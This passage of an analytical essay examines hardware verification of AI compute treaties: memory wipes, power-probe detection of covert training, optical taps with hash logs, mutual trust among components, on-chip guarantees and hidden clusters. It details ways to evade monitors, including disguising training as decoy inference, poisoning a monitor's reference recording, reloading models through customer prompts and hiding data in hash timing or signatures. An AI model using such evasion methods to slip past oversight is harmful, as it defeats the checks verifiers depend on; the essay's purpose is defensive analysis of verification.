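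Disks are far slower to fill. When Amodo Design filled a 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s, the speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, and the whole drive took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would need about 24 hours if it filled its drives one after another. Filling them in parallel might cut the time considerably. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of the day, not counting the time the operator needs to reload its software and models, while a weekly 24-hour wipe would take up a seventh of the cluster's time. Amodo Design wants to study moving the disks out of the trays as one remedy.

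The wipe also has to cover every connected machine at once, or the prover could move data from one to another. The time limit would not prevent this. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server's memory takes one to two microseconds, so a cheat could fetch a missing label from almost anywhere on the site within a millisecond. The operator would therefore have to wipe the whole site together or disconnect the machines first. A much stricter time limit could in principle distinguish data in a server's own memory, which takes about 0.1 microseconds to fetch, from data in a neighbour's, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this. A test with that limit could also check at any time whether a server holds the model the prover has declared.

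The sampling rule for hashes applies here too, so finding a small hidden file takes many questions. A 500 GB model is 0.1 per cent of a 500 TB rack, so about 3,000 questions give a 95 per cent chance of detection. A 5 GB file would take 300,000 questions, or five minutes if each answer took a full millisecond.

Some memory can't be wiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 MB on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on larger systems. But a site with 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 trays of four, and 1 GiB on each would total about 27 TB, enough to hold a very large model split across the trays. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

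Wipes are most useful against long secret training runs. The weights and optimizer state of a 671-billion-parameter model take up about 5.4 TB, while a leak of 5 kbit/s can carry out only 54 MB a day. A prover couldn't save its progress outside before a wipe, so the run would have to start again. But wipes do little against a secret model built elsewhere. If nothing limits incoming data, a prover could reload the model after a wipe by hiding it in customers' prompts. Using 1 per cent of the 11 Gb/s of prompts that reach a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, it could reload a 1 TB model in about 20 hours.

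### Recognising training from the power supply

Verifiers can use a power probe to look for secret training while it is happening. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in electric current, around the supply cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

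A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training is a dip in power draw when the chip updates the weights, which happens because memory speed limits this step.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. They tested one classifier that knew only honest recordings and another that had also learned from the three other disguises. The ranges below are 95 per cent intervals, and the loss of speed is for four of the models:

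| Disguise | Detected by the first classifier | Detected by the second classifier | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update split into pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The last disguise works best because the update that reveals it takes up only about 1 per cent of the recording. Adding a rule that looks for a single brief dip in power raised the second classifier's detection rate to between 98 and 100 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after studying this disguise and set its threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their honest recordings. It may therefore do less well against a disguise that nobody has anticipated.

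The chip's own sensors are a poor substitute, because the operator can falsify their readings. An external probe avoids that problem, but the prover may worry about what else it reveals, since other researchers have reconstructed models from similar signals. A probe that samples less often might be an acceptable compromise. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent.

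If 3 per cent of five-second recordings get the wrong label, 100,000 GPUs produce about 3,000 wrong labels every five seconds. A monitor therefore has to combine many recordings before it raises an alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests such a monitor. It learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so the verifier needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would set off about three false alarms per second, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

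A more dangerous weakness is that the monitor learns to treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the declared work. Kimpson found that the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. To prevent this, the verifier would have to make the reference recording on a machine whose work it could check, for example during a replay in the sealed facility.

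Neither study covers all the conditions in a real cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, and their inference recordings cover models processing input text, but not generating output. More importantly, both studies were designed to detect training. Secretly running an existing model to do research is also inference, so a classifier that separates training from inference would label it as permitted work.

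Measuring total power use doesn't close that gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much hidden computation, as a share of the declared machines' capacity, a power recording can't rule out. Measurements on A100 GPUs gave 116 per cent in the worst case, and a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the tightest restrictions considered, the share falls to 5.9 per cent.

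That is a large improvement, but on a site with 100,000 GPUs it would still allow 5,900 GPUs' worth of secret work. At 1,000 tokens per second each, those GPUs could produce about 500 billion reasoning tokens a day.

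## Who has to trust which component

Every leak rate and detection rate given so far depends on equipment that one side supplied and the other has reason to suspect. Cankaya and colleagues argue that their design needs no processor that both sides trust. This claim holds up fairly well, but the design makes both sides depend more on glass fibres, inspectors and the walls of the building.

### What each side has to believe

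The table covers the Secure Gateway Device together with the replay facility from Cankaya's overview.

| Component | The verifier must believe | The prover must believe | What fails otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | It copies all the traffic that crosses the link | It shows the prover everything the verifier receives | Data leave without a hash, or secrets reach the verifier |
| Hashing processor | It hashes the real traffic, and nobody has altered it | Its only output is the fibre that the prover watches | The log describes invented traffic, or the real traffic leaks |
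| Warden | It overwrites the free header fields and keeps to its schedule | It doesn't change, insert or drop data | Hidden messages leave, or the verifier can disrupt the cluster |
| Random-number source | The prover can't predict the verifier's numbers | The verifier can't predict the prover's numbers | Headers carry messages, or an attacker can hijack connections |
| Clock | The prover can't slow or reset it | Both sides record the same arrival times | Secret work drops out of the accounts, or an honest prover looks late |
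| Replay computers | Its own cluster repeats the work correctly | Nothing leaves except the agreed verdict | False records pass, or weights leak |
| Building | The tapped cables are the only way in or out | The verifier's equipment contains no transmitter | Results bypass the taps, or secrets do |
| Guards and inspectors | Nobody swaps devices or carries data out | Nobody spies or plants devices | Either side can undo the other safeguards |

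Trust in the building's security and its guards matters most, because the other trust assumptions depend on it. If the prover's staff can enter the tap room unobserved, they can replace the verifier's hashing processor with a replica that reports whatever they like.

Cankaya sorts the equipment by how closely people have to watch it. Guards, cameras and sensors constantly monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps and everyone who enters. Inspectors check random samples of the splitters, seals and sensors. Neither side trusts a chip that it didn't make and assemble at home, even after an inspection. Neither side trusts foreign software either, unless someone can prove mathematically that it does only what its specification allows.

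Both sides record when each hash arrives, and the verifier also uses time to work out how much work the cluster could have done. If the prover could make the verifier's clock run 10 per cent slow, a tenth of the cluster's working time would go uncounted. A clock on the verifier's own territory is safe from this, and an error that large, 2.4 hours a day, would be obvious anyway. Timed memory tests are more vulnerable, because they need a clock close to the servers and allow a millisecond or less for each answer.

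### How each side watches the other's devices

The verifier's processor computes a hash of the traffic and sends it down a fibre to a device that belongs to the prover. This device sends the hash on with its own laser, on a fixed schedule. Splitters on the link give one copy to the prover and another to the verifier's processor.

The prover compares its copy of the signal with the hash it calculated from its own record of the traffic, so it can detect any stolen data the processor adds. The processor compares its copy with the hash it sent, so it can detect any change the prover's device makes to the hash. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the prover from using its copy to disturb the verifier's copy.

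The prover needs this check because a hash looks like random data. Nobody can tell by looking at 32 bytes whether they are a real hash or a piece of an encrypted model. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends 200 million frames per second, with 150 frames to a hash, produces about 1.33 million hashes per second:

1.33 × 10^6 × 32 bytes ≈ 43 MB/s

A dishonest tap that replaced every hash with stolen data could leak a one-terabyte model in about six and a half hours. If the tap sent only one hash-tree root per second, the same theft would take about 990 years. Hash trees would therefore protect the prover even if its own checks failed for a while.

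Comparing a hash after it has left can reveal a theft but not prevent it. The prover could prevent it by having its device hold each hash until its own calculation agrees. The device could then also hold back genuine hashes, but the verifier would notice that they were missing.

It also matters who owns the last laser on each fibre. Light can carry signals that an ordinary receiver ignores, so the side that fears a leak should re-send the data with its own laser. The prover should therefore own the last laser on the fibre to the verifier, and the verifier should own the last laser to send the cluster's outgoing data before they leave the monitored area. Just beyond that point, the prover's encrypting gateway re-sends the data with its own laser, which removes any signal the verifier's equipment might have added for a listener outside.

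The replay facility applies the same idea to whole computers. It releases a verdict only when its clusters agree, so a cluster that gives false results can block a verdict but can't get a false record approved by itself. Cankaya cites two research systems as precedents. In TrustGuard, a small "sentry" chip repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back any output it hasn't checked. The prototype needed 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for a formal proof. SAFER PATH runs a program across banks of untrusted processors.

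Neither system reproduces the conditions of a treaty. TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts the sentry. The SAFER PATH prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so a single flaw could have affected all of them.

### What the arrangement still takes on trust

Each side still needs processors that it can trust independently, and few states can easily make them. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip designers rely on offshore factories, especially for the most advanced chips. Even an optical receiver contains a sophisticated signal processor that turns light into bits. Cankaya says securing the supply of such processors for a single country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with his target of deployment within weeks or months.

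Simple devices reduce the problem. A hashing tap doesn't need a cutting-edge chip, so a state with older factories could perhaps make its own. Using an FPGA, as the Infodas network card does, also makes sabotage at the factory harder, although a saboteur could still target its inputs and outputs, which are in fixed places. Cankaya also wants each tap to consist of several devices, from different suppliers, that check one another's hashes, so that a saboteur would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

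Trust in the optics is easier to justify. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, and an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it contains no electronics. Cankaya wants splitters that staff can replace without interrupting the link, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice. But a fused splitter divides light in proportions that vary with wavelength, so the laboratory should test it at every wavelength the fibre can carry, not only the one the link uses.

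Random inspection is a poor defence at the edge, where one altered splitter could leave a whole link unmonitored. If a site has 150 tapped links, one of them with an altered splitter, inspectors who remove ten splitters at random have only a 7 per cent chance of finding it. They should check all 150, which is feasible at the edge but not for the thousands of links inside a cluster.

Mutual observation also does not cover a cable that has no splitter. Someone has to find every cable, install the taps and keep them running. Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. A well-timed disturbance in the power supply can make a chip skip a step in its calculation, so if the prover supplies the electricity, the verifier's processor needs at least its own battery and filter.

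Alarms raise a similar difficulty, because when the verifier's device detects a disagreement, it has to report it through a line in the prover's building, which the prover could cut. The steady stream of hashes partly solves this, because the verifier can treat any interruption as an alarm, but the verifier still wouldn't know what went wrong.

The prover might also discard selected hashes on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign the root of a growing hash tree, so that the verifier would notice any gap. But signatures can carry hidden messages, as Simmons found in the missile case. The prover can't check for these by recomputing the signature, as it can with a hash, because it doesn't have the key. The signed roots would therefore reopen a channel that the hashes had closed. A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message would avoid this.

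### Attacks by the verifier

A dishonest verifier may want to steal the prover's secrets or damage the cluster. Cankaya points out that even with a fully compromised tap, the verifier would have to get the stolen data out. It could try to send the data over the monitored fibre or a physical channel such as radio, or it could corrupt an inspector or a guard.

The tap could send correct hashes over the fibre but hide a message in their timing. If it delayed each hash by one of 16 intervals, each hash would carry four bits, for a total rate of about 5.3 Mb/s. A one-terabyte model would take 17 days to send at that rate. The prover's re-sending device removes this signal by sending the hashes on a fixed schedule. Hiding a message in the order of the hashes would also fail, because the prover's own record shows the correct order.

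Deliberate errors are harder to stop. A cluster of this size produces about 115 billion hashes a day, so the position of one wrong or missing hash can carry almost 37 bits. Eight such errors could leak a 256-bit encryption key. The overview proposes a limit on faults in the replay facility. The taps need one too, and it would have to be low enough that the first few mismatches trigger an investigation.

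A tap could also store the traffic it copies until someone takes it away for repair. Splitters can be sent to a laboratory because they have no memory. Any device with both memory and access to the traffic should stay in the building or be destroyed there while the prover watches.

An active tap such as the warden could do more direct harm, because all traffic passes through it in both directions. It could change an answer, corrupt an incoming dataset or insert a command to the servers. The prover can compare what enters the warden with what leaves it, since only certain header fields may differ and both sides know which numbers those fields should contain. But the comparison may again come too late, since a single malicious command might be enough to cause harm.

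Encryption inside the building protects better against tampering by the warden. Modern encryption adds a check value to each message, which the warden can't forge without the key, so the receiving server rejects any altered data. The warden can still clean the headers, which remain readable. Encryption does require the prover to keep the session keys. The passive splitters inside the cluster don't pose a tampering risk.

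The simplest sabotage is to switch the warden off. At Cankaya's earlier estimate of $66,000 a day for each unit of 256 GPUs, a site with 200,000 GPUs would lose about $51 million a day if all its wardens were switched off. Spare hardware protects against breakdowns, but not against a hidden command that stops every warden of the same make.

The assumption of a covert adversary offers the prover little reassurance here. A verifier that fears exposure won't sabotage a cluster in peacetime, but it may stop caring about exposure in a war or a serious crisis. The prover could insist on a sealed bypass cable, which it could connect in an emergency by visibly breaking the seal and suspending the agreement, but the verifier would have to guard that cable too.

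Cankaya proposes that the prover guard against corrupt inspectors by requiring teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This remedy is old and imperfect, but it suits a setting where both sides expect some spying.

### Verification inside the chip

The main alternatives put more trust in the AI chips, as confidential computing does, or in devices attached to them. *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEG) (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both shows whether anyone has tampered with them. In the strongest version, all the AI chip's network traffic passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the chip's internal operation.

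| | Taps at the edge | FlexHEG | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose chips must be sound | Each side's own | A jointly audited open design and the factory that makes it | The AI chip manufacturer's |
| Time to cover the hardware | Months to a few years | 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips, less for add-ons | Already in some chips, others may need replacing |
| Evidence | Hashes of what enters and leaves | The work of each AI chip | The software and model each machine has loaded |

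Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general, with 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years for them to spread.

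Petrie and Aarne wanted their system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that is no longer realistic for the version built into chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, as a research topic. It found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Add-on devices would be ready sooner, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could separate them from the chip more easily and that they need extra protection in the supply chain.

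On-chip features provide much more detailed evidence because they can record what each chip does. Baker and colleagues think these features could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error. Existing chips count many of their own operations, but these counters are meant for debugging. Anyone who controls the firmware can tamper with them, so a verifier can't rely on them against a hostile operator.

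FlexHEG tolerates a few corrupted devices, while the edge design has far fewer devices to check but needs every one of them to work. A site with 200,000 AI chips might need 200,000 guarantee processors for FlexHEG but only about 150 tapping devices at the edge. If inspectors examine 3,000 guarantee processors at random and find no fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent are altered. That leaves up to 200 uncontrolled chips, too few for a frontier training run. But one altered tap on a 400 Gb/s link could let a one-terabyte model out in 20 seconds.

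If inspecting a sampled guarantee processor also destroyed the AI chip, 3,000 inspections would cost about $140 million at Colossus 1's price per GPU. Sampling helps only if inspectors can recognise a sabotaged chip.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined that problem in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026). They considered possible attacks from a chip's design to its manufacture and found that no existing countermeasure is sufficient alone. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. Neutral inspectors, and ways for companies to share data without revealing trade secrets, would help overcome the industry's secrecy.

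A supplier could hide a malicious circuit in a design that it licenses to the chip's maker, or someone could swap the silicon inside a finished package. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors. This added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. A software update can't repair such a chip. NIST also considers attackers at different points in the supply chain who work together to plant hidden circuits.

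According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya and colleagues take the Oxford study as a reason to avoid jointly trusted chips altogether. That is sound for the near term, but the study's findings apply equally to the chips that each side has to trust by itself, so owning a chip helps only if the owner also controls the factory that made it.

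Verification may not need perfect protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than equipment that nobody can tamper with. Petrie and Aarne agree for records of past work. For promises about future work, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in, because a state that has decided to leave the agreement no longer fears discovery.

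### Clusters that nobody has declared

Network taps can't reveal an undeclared cluster, so a prover with enough hidden chips could do its forbidden work there. Cankaya and colleagues put this problem outside the scope of their device, which is reasonable for an engineering paper, but an agreement has to cover it.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so an error of 1 per cent would hide 202,000, about as many as Colossus 1 contains. Hidden chips don't have to be in one place either. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres too. Strict monitoring may also make hiding chips more attractive, because hidden chips avoid the expense of fixed software, record-keeping and memory wipes.

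One reply is that a useful cluster is hard to conceal. Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. If each rack of 72 GPUs draws at least 110 kilowatts, 10,000 GPUs would need at least 15 megawatts before cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists electricity monitoring and infrared images as ways to find such sites. These methods work less well if the prover divides the chips among ten buildings, because each building's load of about 1.5 megawatts could belong to an ordinary business.

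To track chips, inspectors could keep a register of every advanced chip and visit declared sites to check that randomly chosen chips are still there. If 0.1 per cent were missing, a sample of 3,000 would probably reveal it, but that share of the world's stock is still 20,000 chips. Inspectors also couldn't find a chip that was never registered, so registration would have to begin at the factory, which is easier while only a few companies make advanced chips.

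Chips could also enforce the register themselves by requiring periodic permits, as in offline licensing. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add this to existing chips, though these vary in how well they protect their firmware. Without permits, a smuggled chip would be of little use in a secret building. Taps can't offer anything similar, which may be the best argument for continuing to develop on-chip mechanisms. But whoever issues the permits could switch off the prover's chips, so several parties would have to approve any refusal to issue one.

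Finally, secret clusters need staff, who might expose the site through whistleblower programmes, interviews or intelligence work, which Baker and colleagues count among their layers of verification. If each of 200 people has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is less than 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. A state would choose loyal people and threaten them, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear.

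Harack and colleagues say that states can't reliably learn from outside what another state computes, but can observe its investments in chips and power. Intelligence agencies could therefore look for unexplained buildings, while taps account for the chips in the known ones. The verifier would also need the right to visit a suspicious building, and could treat a refusal as a breach.

The objection is decisive against an agreement that relies on taps alone. It is weaker against a combined scheme, because a prover that wants to cheat at scale must hide chips, electricity and people for years. A violator satisfied with a few thousand chips could still evade a combined scheme.

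### How far anyone has tested the claims

Nobody has yet published the results of an attack on a complete system of this kind. Cankaya and colleagues tested the logic of their warden in software, but that simulation provides little evidence about a real splitter, a tampered processor or a bribed guard. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both on-chip and off-chip verification until research progresses substantially.

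A planned test in Europe should provide some of the missing evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, which will fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The servers will keep doing real work while the equipment checks where they are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded.

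Lucid sells verification systems, so it has an interest in a good result. To guard against this, the institute runs the red team, which tries to defeat the system, and doesn't show Lucid the test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the parties also agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures. The red team will try to replace firmware, forge the chips' signed reports, falsify power readings, route data around the monitors and tamper with the hardware.

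Lucid Computing cites a review in which Amodo Design grades tap installation, physical security and replay server security as "not on track". Amodo Design also reports that work on attacking replay systems has not started.

However, the testbed will not settle the central claim about mutual distrust. Its monitors commit to statistics about the traffic and never copy the full contents, so they don't produce the record of hashes that the Secure Gateway Device depends on. The design also uses confidential computing and Lucid's own devices, and its published description doesn't include two rival parties watching each other through splitters. Most of the planned attacks are ones a dishonest operator would attempt, so the verifier's opportunities for theft and sabotage will go largely untested.

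One of the project's targets is also too loose for a large site. Lucid Computing wants to estimate computing work from power readings with an error of at most 10 per cent. On 16 GPUs, that is less than two GPUs' worth of work, but on 100,000 it could be up to 10,000 GPUs' worth. The company says that the system is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the equipment can't detect undeclared clusters. It expects the hardest parts of scaling up to be the number of devices and making sure that workers have installed them correctly.
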